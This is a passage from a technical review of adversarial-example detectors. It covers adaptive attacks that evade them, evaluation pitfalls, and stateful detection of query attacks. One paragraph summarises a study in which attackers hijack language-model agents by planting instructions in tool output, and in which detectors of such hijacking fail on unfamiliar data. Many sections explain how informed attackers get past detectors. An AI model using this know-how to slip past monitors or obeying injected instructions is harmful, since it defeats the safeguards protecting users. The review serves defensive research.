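|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.867 / 0.826 | 0.727 / 0.564 | 0.771 / 0.903 | 0.789 / 0.764 |
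| 5% | 0.910 / 0.933 | 0.802 / 0.758 | 0.838 / 0.944 | 0.850 / 0.878 |
| 10% | 0.916 / 0.943 | 0.821 / 0.819 | 0.830 / 0.947 | 0.856 / 0.903 |
| 25% | 0.905 / 0.942 | 0.824 / 0.869 | 0.834 / 0.943 | 0.854 / 0.918 |
| 100% | 0.888 / 0.932 | 0.840 / 0.870 | 0.821 / 0.954 | 0.850 / 0.918 |

With 1% of the data, retraining was better on average than reusing an old detector, even though reuse should help most when data is scarce. On STL-10, which has far fewer labelled images than the other two datasets, retraining stayed ahead at 5% and was level at 10%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that a few examples are not enough to learn a reliable correction. On SVHN, however, GraphRectify was well ahead at every share of the data.

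Averaged over all the tests, GraphRectify had an AUROC of 0.877 and retraining had 0.840. It isn't clear that reusing the old detector's knowledge produced this gain. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the old graph module but removed the correction, the AUROC was 0.819, below retraining. It was also 0.819 when they kept the correction but didn't give it the old network's activations. The improvement therefore depended on running each image through both networks, whereas the retrained detector used only one. A fairer comparison would be with a new detector trained on both networks' activations, which they didn't test.

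The training schedule may also have favoured GraphRectify. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the retrained detector was trained for five passes, each limited to 20 batches of 128 images. GraphRectify had the same five passes, but its graph module had already been trained for ten on the old network. More data didn't help the retrained detector on CIFAR-10, where its score fell from 0.916 with 10% of the data to 0.888 with all of it, so longer training might have closed some of the gap. But on SVHN, the retrained detector had 30 passes and still did much worse than GraphRectify, so a short schedule can't fully explain the difference. GraphRectify also requires the defender to keep the old classifier and run it on every input.

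Detectors of hijacked language-model agents can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. These agents use tools such as email and web browsers, and an attacker can hijack them by planting instructions in the text a tool returns. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic records of agents' tool use, and tested them on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded runs. The detectors' AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, although one of them reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo alone. About 70% of the AgentDojo records contained no tool that appears in AgentDrift, so detectors that rely on tool names had little information to use. Within each collection, surface details such as fixed attack phrases also separated hijacked runs from normal ones, but these details didn't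 separate them in the other collection. AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, was trained on neither collection and scored 0.930. At its standard threshold, though, it would raise more than nine false alarms for every correct one if 2% of runs were hijacked.

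## Whether a detector holds against an attacker who knows it

An attacker who doesn't know about a detector has no reason to avoid leaving the trace it detects. A high detection rate against such an attacker shows that ordinary attacks tend to leave this trace, but not that an input must carry it to fool the classifier.

An attacker who knows the detector looks for inputs without it. Write f for the classifier, D for the detector's score and τ for the threshold above which the system refuses. For an image x of class y, this attacker wants an altered image x′ that satisfies

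$$d(x,x') \leq \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq y, \qquad D(x') \leq \tau$$

Once the defender has chosen a detector, D is a fixed function of the pixels, so the attacker can search for changes that lower it, much as ordinary attacks search for changes that raise the classifier's loss.

A budget of 8/255 allows 17 whole-number settings for most of the 3,072 values in a small colour image, which gives the attacker about 10^3,780 altered versions of one image to search. A detector could reject all but a tiny fraction of the versions that fool the classifier and still leave many for the attacker to find.

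A trace therefore gives security only if every misleading input within the budget must have it. Certified detectors come with a proof that this holds. For all other detectors, the evidence is that somebody searched for an exception and didn't find one, and a weak search can miss exceptions that exist.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner searched for such exceptions in ten detectors proposed in seven papers over the previous year. Three detectors used a second network. Three used principal component analysis, which describes each input by how far it lies along a set of directions, ordered by how much ordinary inputs vary along them. Two compared the statistics of attacked and ordinary images, and two blurred the image or randomised the network to see whether the answer changed.

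They tested the detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using classifiers that were 99.4% and 91.5% accurate. The attackers had zero, limited or perfect knowledge of the detector.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

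The table gives results for five of the detectors. Carlini and Wagner used the CW attack, which sets no fixed limit on the size of the change to the input. An informed attacker therefore nearly always succeeds, so the last column shows how much each detector increased the average ℓ2 length of that change.

| Detector | Data | Unaware attacker | Average change without detector → informed attacker with detector |
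|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 98.5% caught | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate image classifier (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 98% caught | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network on hidden layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, 28% of ordinary images refused | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | caught | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 75% caught | 2.05 → 3.68 |

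An informed attacker got past both the extra class and the separate image classifier every time with a change only about a tenth longer, despite their excellent results in the third column. Knowing the exact parameters made little difference. An attacker who trained a substitute for the extra-class network on separate data succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 5.3, compared with 98% and 5.1 for the same kind of attack on an unprotected network.

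A detector's results can depend heavily on the attack, even when nobody is trying to evade detection. The detector of Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images but did far worse against CW. The batch test of Grosse and colleagues had recognised FGSM digits in groups of 50, but it could not distinguish 100 CW digits from ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images.

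The detector based on dropout uncertainty held up best. The first informed attack on it failed, and it still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the quantity the attack minimised, which was poorly suited to the search method. When they replaced it with a better one, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector resists informed attackers.

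Evading the dropout detector on CIFAR-10 took a change about five times as large as the one needed to fool the unprotected network. The attacker doesn't know which units the network will switch off, so the altered image has to work for nearly all the possible choices. Carlini and Wagner call this detector the only one of the ten they did not completely break, though people still couldn't see the changes that evaded it on CIFAR-10.

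The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them from the papers. They found the detector of Metzen and colleagues very hard to train. Poor copies could explain some of the low detection rates against attackers unaware of the detector, but are less likely to explain the success of the informed attacks, which also defeated copies that worked well.

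### Why MNIST results misled

One of the detectors based on principal components relied on a real difference between attacked and ordinary digits. Attacked digits had unusually large values along the directions in which ordinary digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the edges of the images. MNIST centers each digit on a black background, so the outermost pixels of an ordinary image are almost always exactly zero. An ordinary attack changes these pixels slightly, and the detector responds to that change.

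The difference comes from the border that MNIST's makers put around each digit. The photographs in CIFAR-10 have no such border, and the same measurement showed no detectable difference there. Even on MNIST, an attacker can leave the border unchanged, and attacks limited to the directions in which digits vary evaded the detector.

Kernel density also worked on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, an informed attacker had to make changes nearly twice as large, which people could begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the altered image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, so the detector would usually have rated it less suspicious. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the detector is effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an image to the class of the most similar training images. Related methods were already known to resist attacks on MNIST.

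The CIFAR-10 result seems to contradict Feinman and colleagues, who had found lower density for most attacked images. But they compared attacked images with noisy copies rather than the originals, and they used a different network. Lee and colleagues later found that density also worked poorly as a detector on a ResNet, the type of network Carlini and Wagner used. Attacked images may have lower density in some networks but not in others.

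MNIST digits are also harder to attack. Fooling the unprotected classifier took an average change of 2.05 on MNIST but only 0.169 on CIFAR-10, even though a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values to change. Larger changes are easier to detect, which probably explains part of the difference between the two datasets and would make a detector tested only on MNIST look better than it is.

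### Evaluations that designers believed were adaptive

Researchers responded to these results by attacking their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers in 2017 included an attack designed for the defence they proposed, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether these evaluations were good enough, they chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and at least partly defeated all of them, using only known techniques.

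"Nearly all" slightly overstates the proportion in this sample, because their own summaries describe three of the thirteen papers as lacking an adaptive evaluation. They also picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the thirteen are not a random sample of the field. But they reported on every defence they picked, and the designers of twelve confirmed that the attacks worked.

Five of the thirteen defences included a detector:

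| Detector | Result under the new attack |
|---|---|
| Compares the class scores before and after adding noise | Accuracy of 0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
| Refuses inputs with unusual class scores from a generative model | Accuracy of 1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
| Checks whether half of a recording gives the same transcript as the whole | Attack always succeeds, with a median change of 46 instead of 41 on a 16-bit scale |
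| Uses one adversarially trained detector per class | Accuracy falls from 30% to 11% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
| Checks stability under noise and distance to a class boundary | Accuracy below 1% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with no attacks detected |

The designers had usually made a serious effort to attack their own defences, but their attacks failed for different reasons. Some reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without checking that it suited their own. Some built an attack with so many parts that the search got stuck. Others chose an objective that didn't match success, so even a perfect search would have failed. For instance, the attack on the class-by-class detectors was designed to fool every detector at once, although the system uses only the detector for the class it predicts.

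Tramèr and colleagues found attacked images that look normal on both tests used by the last detector in the table. The first test adds noise, which changes the class of attacked images close to a boundary. The second attacks the image again, which is unusually hard if the image has been pushed far past a boundary. The detector's designers had a plausible reason to assume that every attacked image would fail at least one test, but some images between these extremes pass both.

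Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of attacks can replace one designed for the defence being tested. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build an insecure defence that stops it. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) then attacked four later detectors with changes of about 8/255. The detectors were set to refuse 5% of ordinary images, but they refused none of the attacked images, and the accuracy of the classifiers they protected fell to 0%.

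### How to recognise a weak evaluation

Readers can spot some weak evaluations from the reported numbers. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because it could replace the image with an ordinary picture of something else. Tramèr and colleagues suspected an error in the speech detector's evaluation because its unlimited attack sometimes failed. They were equally suspicious of the claim that an image classifier kept nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel could change by half its range, which is enough to turn any picture grey.

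An attack's success rate should also never fall as the perturbation budget grows. Every change allowed under a small budget is allowed under a larger one, so an attack that succeeds less often with a larger budget is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

Many weak evaluations show none of these signs. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct check, which they compare to the unit tests that programmers write for their code. They change the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists near each test image, then see whether the original attack can find it. For one image x, the test works like this:

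1. Draw many random points well inside the perturbation budget around x, and at least one point exactly at its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the network except the last. Replace the last layer with a new one that has two outputs, and train it to separate the inner points from the edge point.
3. Run the evaluation's attack on the new network, starting from x.

If f* stands for the layers they keep and g for the new layer, the modified classifier is

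$$h(x) = g(f^*(x)), \qquad h = 0 \text{ on } x \text{ and the inner points}, \qquad h = 1 \text{ on the edge point}$$

The edge point is an allowed change that alters the answer, so the attack has something to find. If the new layer can't separate the points perfectly, Zimmermann and colleagues skip the image. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and they require at least 0.95. A low score means that the attack's failure against the original defence is very weak evidence that the defence is secure, though it doesn't prove that the defence is insecure.

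A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the edge point must be one that the detector accepts, so the attack has to change the answer without triggering a refusal. But the detector's designers tuned it for the original task, and it may refuse almost nothing in the new one, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The inverted version plants a point that the detector refuses, and the attack must find an altered image that triggers a refusal. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both versions.

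Zimmermann and colleagues applied the tests to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences. Eleven evaluations failed, including those of all three detectors. Two of the defences had not been broken before, and one of them was a detector that analyses the classifier's activations. Its designers had attacked only the classifier, and their attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

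The tests missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack itself worked, but its users had aimed it away from the label the classifier predicted rather than away from the correct label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not reveal this problem because the modified network never misclassifies the starting image. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that even random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time.

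Zimmermann and colleagues also always report the success rate of random changes, because the difficulty of the test is adjustable. They recommend starting with the hardest setting and making the test easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. Without a comparison to random changes at that setting, this procedure would let almost any attack pass.

An attack can also break a defence and still fail the test, as four of the thirteen improved attacks did. In those cases, a better attack might have done more damage. The tests are most useful when an attack has failed and its users want to claim that the defence is secure. All thirteen defences were breakable, so these results can't show how the tests perform on a secure defence.

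### Training a detector on informed attacks

If an informed attacker can find inputs that the detector misses, the defender can find them first and train on them. Metzen and colleagues did a small version of this in 2017. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper based their detector, RADAR, entirely on this approach in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024).

RADAR leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a second image network as the detector. The second network first learns to recognise PGD images. It then trains for another 20 passes through the data on equal numbers of ordinary images and images altered to fool both networks. With φ for the detector's weights, the goal is

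$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon} \big(L_{\mathrm{cls}}(x+\delta,y) + L_{\mathrm{det}}(x+\delta,\text{adversarial})\big)\right]$$

This is the min-max problem of adversarial training, with the detector learning in place of the classifier.

Lapid and colleagues trained six detectors of different designs on each of three collections, using a budget of 16/255. They used the method of Bryniarski and colleagues for the informed attack. The table shows averages over the six detectors. An attack succeeds if it fools the classifier and passes the detector when the detector's false positive rate is 5%.

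| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 50 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before RADAR training | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AUROC after | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Attack success before | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| Attack success after | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Before this training, all the detectors had an AUROC of 1.00 against plain PGD, so they would have looked perfect in an evaluation that used only attackers unaware of them. After the training, most detectors also worked on attacks against classifiers they had not trained with, usually with an AUROC of 0.99 or more.

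These results would be extraordinary if they held. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers is 94.2% accurate on ordinary images, and its detector missed no attacks at a 5% false positive rate. By the conversion in Tramèr's audit, its robust accuracy with detection is at least 89% at 16/255. This implies that a classifier could reach 89% robust accuracy at 8/255, whereas the best one he listed in 2021 reached 79% at only 4/255.

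The attack also appears to have been too weak. Lapid and colleagues report that detection generally improves as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attacks succeeded up to 17% of the time, with the higher rates at smaller budgets. An attacker allowed the full budget of 16/255 could make a smaller change instead, so the near-zero success rates at that budget understate what an attacker can do. Similarly, Gong and colleagues found that a detector trained on large changes missed small ones.

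After training, the attack's progress also stalled after a few steps. Lapid and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but progress would stall in the same way if the search had got stuck. They don't report an active test, which could help distinguish robustness from a stuck search. They mostly tested with the attack they had trained on, and their other informed attack is a close variant of it.

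Lapid and colleagues compare RADAR with four earlier detectors at 8/255 and report a "robust accuracy" of 99.8%, against 89.8% for ContraNet and 0% for the other three. This number appears to be the share of attacks that fail, because the figures for the three weakest detectors equal 100% minus the success rates that Bryniarski and colleagues had published. No system built on these CIFAR-10 classifiers could reach 99.8% on the measure used for Tramèr's audit, because the classifiers get at least 5% of ordinary images wrong. At the threshold Lapid and colleagues use, RADAR also rejects one ordinary image in twenty, although they say it involves no trade-off with ordinary accuracy because the classifier doesn't change.

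RADAR's figures come from the team that designed it. The closest outside check is Tramèr and colleagues' test of the detectors trained separately for each class, which also learned from adversarial examples. A better attack removed most of that system's accuracy. The accuracy of a variant that used the detectors themselves as the classifier fell from 55% to 37%, slightly below that of ordinary adversarial training. Detectors trained on attacks can keep some robustness under a stronger attack, but much less than their designers reported.

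### Signature-guided training

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, use a second model that names the object in the image instead of judging whether the image is adversarial. This model, the verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier. The classifier then stays fixed while the verifier learns to give the correct label for altered images. If the classifier predicts class ŷ and the verifier gives that class a probability π(ŷ | x), the suspicion score is

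$$A(x) = 1 - \pi(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a cat image as a dog. If the verifier assigns "dog" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9 and the system will probably reject the image. The defender sets a separate threshold for each predicted class so that about 5% of ordinary images score above it.

The signatures help to make difficult training examples. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 activations in the classifier that best separate genuine members of the class from images altered to look like members. The typical values of these activations form the class's signature. Each difficult example must push the classifier towards a chosen wrong class, push the verifier away from the correct class, and bring the activations close to the wrong class's signature. In use, the system runs each network once per image and doesn't need the signatures.

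Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested each detector with an attack aimed at it. They kept only altered images that made the classifier give a chosen wrong answer, and checked that the changes to each image stayed within the allowed limit. The table shows the share of those images that each detector accepted, so lower is better. The older scores were confidence, energy (a summary of all the class scores), a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and a logistic regression on activations.

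| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Best of four older scores, PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Verifier, CW-style attack at ℓ2 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The verifier is clearly better than the older scores, which an informed attacker can evade almost every time, but it still accepts more than half of the successful PGD attacks. Two other ℓ∞ attacks, which the verifier was not trained on, gave nearly the same results. This is only modest evidence that the verifier generalizes, since one attack is a refinement of PGD and the other ends with PGD steps against the detector.

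Vashagh and Razavi-Far present the ℓ2 result as a weakness against a different type of change, but the size of the budget matters too. On a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, so an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 allows every change within the ℓ∞ limit and many larger ones. On an STL-10 photograph at its usual size of 96 by 96 pixels, the same ℓ∞ change has an ℓ2 length of about 5.2. The ℓ2 budget is therefore tighter relative to the ℓ∞ limit on STL-10, which may be why the verifier does so much better there.

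The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on ordinary images but not its detection of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a verifier trained without them accepted 51.1% of PGD attacks and had an AUROC of 0.832, compared with 57.2% and 0.791 for the full version. Training on informed attacks mattered far more for detection. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, leaving it out raised the share of accepted attacks from 53.8% to 99.8% and reduced the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.010.

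A verifier that labels altered images correctly is itself an adversarially trained classifier and, as is usual for such classifiers, is less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on them is 85.7%, compared with 93.4% for the fixed classifier. The advantage of using two models is that the system can still return the more accurate classifier's answers. The gain in security is less clear. The PGD results imply a robust accuracy with detection of roughly 40% at most, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 50% for a single adversarially trained network that refuses low-confidence inputs. The attacks differed, but those of Chen and colleagues had the easier task because they could aim for any wrong answer.

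These results, like RADAR's, come from the detector's own designers, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not include RADAR in their comparison. Both teams trained a second network on attacks against the whole system, but RADAR reports that almost no attacks get through at 16/255, while Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that more than half do at 8/255. RADAR's design could be far better, but its results at different budgets suggest that the attack used to test it was more likely weak.

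## Whether black-box attacks are easier to detect

A black-box attacker can't compute gradients on the protected classifier, because its owner keeps the weights private. Attackers commonly get around this in two ways, which give the defender different things to look for.

In a transferred attack, the attacker trains a substitute classifier for the same task, attacks it with full access, and submits the resulting image to the protected network. The defender receives one altered image, which still contains whatever pixel pattern the attack method produces. But the attacker chose the change for its effect on the substitute, so it may disturb the protected network's activations less and may not change the predicted label. A larger change transfers better but is also easier to notice.

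In a query attack, the attacker submits many versions of one image to the real system and uses the outputs to guide further changes. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes two kinds that need only the predicted label. A gradient-estimation attack submits random variations of the current image, counts how often each class is returned, and uses the counts to estimate how to change the image. A boundary-following attack starts from an image of the wrong class and changes it in small steps towards the original, always keeping the wrong label. Both attacks send the defender thousands of near-copies before the final adversarial image.

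### Two findings on transferred attacks

Grosse and colleagues reported in 2017 that their detector, an extra output class for attacks, was more likely to catch inputs transferred from a substitute model than inputs computed directly on the defended network. To simulate a strong attacker, they trained the substitute on the same data as the defended network. The table shows the share of altered inputs that the defended model neither flagged nor classified correctly. In each row, the substitute is the same type of model as the one it imitates.

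| Data and attack | Computed on the defended model | Substitute with an extra class | Ordinary substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, JSMA | 16.2% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| Android malware, JSMA | nearly all | 35.8% | 0.8% |
| Medical data, logistic regression, FGSM | 87.2% | 57.1% | 22.5% |
| Medical data, neural network, FGSM | 0.7% | 0.8% | 24.8% |

In the first three rows, the attack works better the more closely the attacker's model resembles the defended one, including its extra class. The detector is part of the classifier here, so an attacker who computes gradients on the defended model also attacks the detector. An attacker using a substitute model without the extra class can't craft examples to avoid that class. The differences between these rows therefore reflect knowledge of the detector as much as knowledge of the classifier.

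The last row contradicts the general claim. Direct FGSM attacks may push inputs into the extra class, which would explain why they did badly on the medical neural network and why attacks from an ordinary substitute model did better. The pattern in the other rows also depends on the attack method, since Carlini and Wagner later evaded this kind of detector with CW inputs transferred from a substitute model.

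Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied classifiers of electrical activity recorded from the scalp (EEG). One dataset records brain responses to good or bad feedback, and the other records people imagining one of four movements. They tested detectors based on dropout uncertainty, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and Mahalanobis distance on three networks. Their only black-box attack was FGSM transferred from a substitute, so the fairest comparison is with direct FGSM. The table gives average AUROCs, calculated from their results for each network and substitute.

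| Detector | Feedback: direct | Feedback: transferred | Movement: direct | Movement: transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout uncertainty | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| LID | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

The two columns for each dataset cover different sets of inputs. For direct attacks, Chen and Wu kept only inputs that fooled the classifier, but for transferred attacks they kept every altered input, including the many that failed to fool it. On the feedback data, for example, FGSM inputs from one type of substitute lowered a network's accuracy only from about 66% to 58%.

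Counting failed attacks as misses greatly lowers the measured detection rate. On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues transferred FGSM images with a small perturbation budget of 0.1 from an ordinary substitute model. Their network flagged only 55.7% of these images, but it classified another 42.7% correctly and misclassified just 1.6%.

Failed attacks don't explain all of the drop in the brain-signal tests, though. When target and substitute were both EEGNet, a small network designed for these signals, the transferred attack cut accuracy on the feedback data to 13.5%, so it must have fooled the network on about four in five of the inputs it had classified correctly. If LID had ranked those successful attacks as well as it ranked direct ones, with an AUROC of 0.965, and ranked the failed ones no better than chance, its AUROC would have been about 0.87. Chen and Wu measured 0.77, so successful transferred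 attacks also seem to have left a weaker trace in the activations.

A mismatch between training and test attacks is probably not the reason. Chen and Wu also trained the detectors on direct FGSM inputs and tested them on transferred ones. Only dropout uncertainty scored much lower, falling below 0.5 in 13 of 18 tests, although Chen and Wu describe many scores as much lower. LID averaged 0.69, compared with 0.70 after training on transferred inputs.

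The two findings mostly don't conflict. Grosse and colleagues compared an attacker who had access to the detector with one who had less or none, while both of Chen and Wu's attackers ignored the detector and differed only in their access to the classifier. Transferred attacks also caused fewer errors in nearly all of these tests. The brain-signal networks were only about 66% accurate on two classes and 45% on four, so the size of the drop may differ for image classifiers.

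### Training on one kind and testing on the other

In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) found black-box attacks slightly easier to detect. Their detector records a network's activity as a graph. Each node is a unit or channel that responds strongly to the input, and each edge carries the learned weight between two of them. A second network, built to process graphs, classifies the whole graph as ordinary or attacked. This is meant to detect changes in how information moves between layers, which a detector that examines each layer separately could miss.

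One study tested a detector on a CIFAR-10 network against three white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD and a refined version of PGD) and three black-box attacks (the query-based Square and SPSA, and one that transfers images from a substitute model). When training and testing used the same attack, the detector caught 89% to 91% of white-box attacks and 97% to 99% of black-box attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. An earlier graph-based detector in the same comparison also caught fewer images from the two PGD attacks (about 90%) than from the black-box attacks (94% to 96%), although it caught 99.5% of FGSM images. Black-box attacks may be easier to detect because an attacker without exact gradients has to change the image more crudely to get the same effect.

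The detector also worked on the kind of attack it had not trained on. When trained on white-box attacks, it had an AUROC of at least 0.997 on each black-box attack, and it did equally well when trained on black-box attacks and tested on white-box ones. All the percentages in this test are consistent with about 30 attacked and 30 ordinary images per attack. With 30 ordinary images, a single false alarm would be a rate of 3.3%, so the test can't show how the detector performs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

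The size of the attacks is a more serious problem. Ben Hmida and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Changes that large may disturb a network in much the same way however the attacker finds them. They did not test any attacks aimed at the detector. They also measured 16 to 21 seconds to build one graph for this network, but they give 15 to 25 milliseconds elsewhere in the paper.

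### A detector with no information about the classifier

If a detector uses only the pixels, the attacker's access to the classifier can affect detection only by changing the image. Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, tested a detector of this kind. It is a separate network with three layers and about 5,900 weights. Its score, which they call energy, is the average size of a layer's outputs:

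$$E^l = \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{j=1}^{n_l} |z_j^l|$$

Here z_j^l is one of the n_l outputs of layer l. Training proceeds one layer at a time and pushes the energy of ordinary images towards 0.1 and that of attacked images towards a higher target. This higher target rises from 0.9 in the first layer to 2.3 in the last. The defender rejects any image whose energy is above the 95th percentile for a sample of 200 ordinary images.

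Moitra and colleagues trained the detector on CIFAR-100 images altered with PGD to fool a ResNet-18, then used it to protect a VGG19, which has a different architecture. They tested it on white-box attacks computed on the VGG19 and black-box attacks transferred from a third network.

| Attack | AUROC, black-box | AUROC, white-box |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
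| CW | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Square | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| FAB | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random noise | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The attacker's access to the model made almost no difference to detection, but the attack method made a large difference. The detector did no better than chance against FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Random noise scored as high as FGSM, so the detector may respond to noise in general. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the noise in this test also made the classifier wrong on 77% of images. But a defender couldn't treat a rejected image as evidence of an attack.

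The scores in the table are probably not true AUROCs. Moitra and colleagues found that the scores changed with the refusal threshold, but an AUROC doesn't depend on any single threshold. The scores are consistent with the average of two rates at the chosen threshold, the share of attacks caught and the share of ordinary images accepted. If the detector refuses 5% of ordinary images, a score of 0.98 means that it caught nearly every attack, 0.79 means about 63%, and 0.50 means about 5%.

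White-box attacks can cause more errors than black-box attacks even when a detector catches both equally often. Before Moitra and colleagues added the detector, white-box CW images fooled the classifier every time, while CW images transferred from another model fooled it 63% of the time. If the detector misses the same share of each, more white-box images will therefore get through and be misclassified.

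### Detecting the search instead of the image

The detectors described so far judge each image separately. A stateful detector keeps a record of past queries and looks for signs that somebody is searching for an adversarial example. This is possible only against query attacks. A white-box attacker does the whole search on another computer, where the defender can't observe it.

The detector of Chen and colleagues handles each user's queries as follows:

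1. It converts every image the user submits into a list of 256 numbers and stores the list for a limited time.
2. When a new image arrives, it measures the distance from the new list to each stored one and takes the average for the 50 nearest.
3. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query as part of an attack.
4. After a flag, it clears the stored queries, and the service can close the account. Waiting for a random number of further queries makes it harder for the attacker to tell which query caused the flag.

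With E for the network that converts images and q_1 to q_k for the k nearest stored queries, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|E(x)-E(q_i)\|_2$$

Comparing raw pixels would work less well, because even a slight shift or rotation changes many pixel values. Chen and colleagues therefore train the encoder E on pairs of images to produce similar lists of numbers for an image and a shifted, rotated or brightened copy of it, and to keep the lists for unrelated images at least a set distance apart.

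Suppose a detector flags a query when its average distance to the k = 3 nearest stored images is below a threshold of 1. A user who has been uploading holiday photographs submits a new one, and the nearest stored images are at distances 4, 5 and 6. The average is 5, so the detector does nothing. If the user uploads the same photograph again by mistake, the distances are 0, 4 and 5, and the average of 3 is still above the threshold. An attacker who has already submitted many similar copies of an image submits another slightly altered copy, and the distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.3, so the detector flags the query.

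A larger k tolerates more accidental repeats and allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate. But the detector can't flag anything until it has stored k queries. Chen and colleagues chose k = 50 because the benefit levelled off at about that point.

They tested the detector on a CIFAR-10 classifier with two standard query attacks. Both attacks eventually succeeded every time. The gradient-estimation attack took an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 flags, and the boundary-following attack took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both rates are about one flag per 51 queries, so the detector flagged the attacks almost as soon as it had stored enough queries to compare. If every flag closes an account, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one adversarial example.

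Chen and colleagues also attacked their own defence by disguising the queries to look less alike. The most effective version succeeded 76% of the time and triggered an average of 97 flags. Against a simpler detector that compared raw pixels, it triggered only 12. An attacker could avoid flags altogether by waiting for old queries to expire. They estimate that if the service stored queries for 100 hours, producing one adversarial example this way would take more than a year. If it stored the last 10,000 queries instead, they estimate that the attacker would pay about $1,500 in fees at the prices of the time, compared with about $20 without the detector.

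The detector made attacks harder but not impossible. The figure of 97 flags comes from the detector's designers, and a better attack could lower it.

### The trade-off between detection and false positives

An attacker who spreads the queries further apart is harder to detect. The defender can respond by raising the distance threshold, but will then flag more ordinary users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives this trade-off for a simple model.

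Suppose each input is a single number. The detector rounds it to the nearest whole number and flags a query that rounds to the same value as an earlier one. Ordinary inputs cluster around different whole numbers, and a false positive can happen when one strays far enough to round to the wrong value. The attacker takes an ordinary input and adds random noise with standard deviation β. The detection rate then satisfies

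$$\alpha^{det} \leq 1 - 2\left(1-\Phi\left(\tfrac{0.5}{\beta}\right)\right)(1-\alpha^{fp})$$

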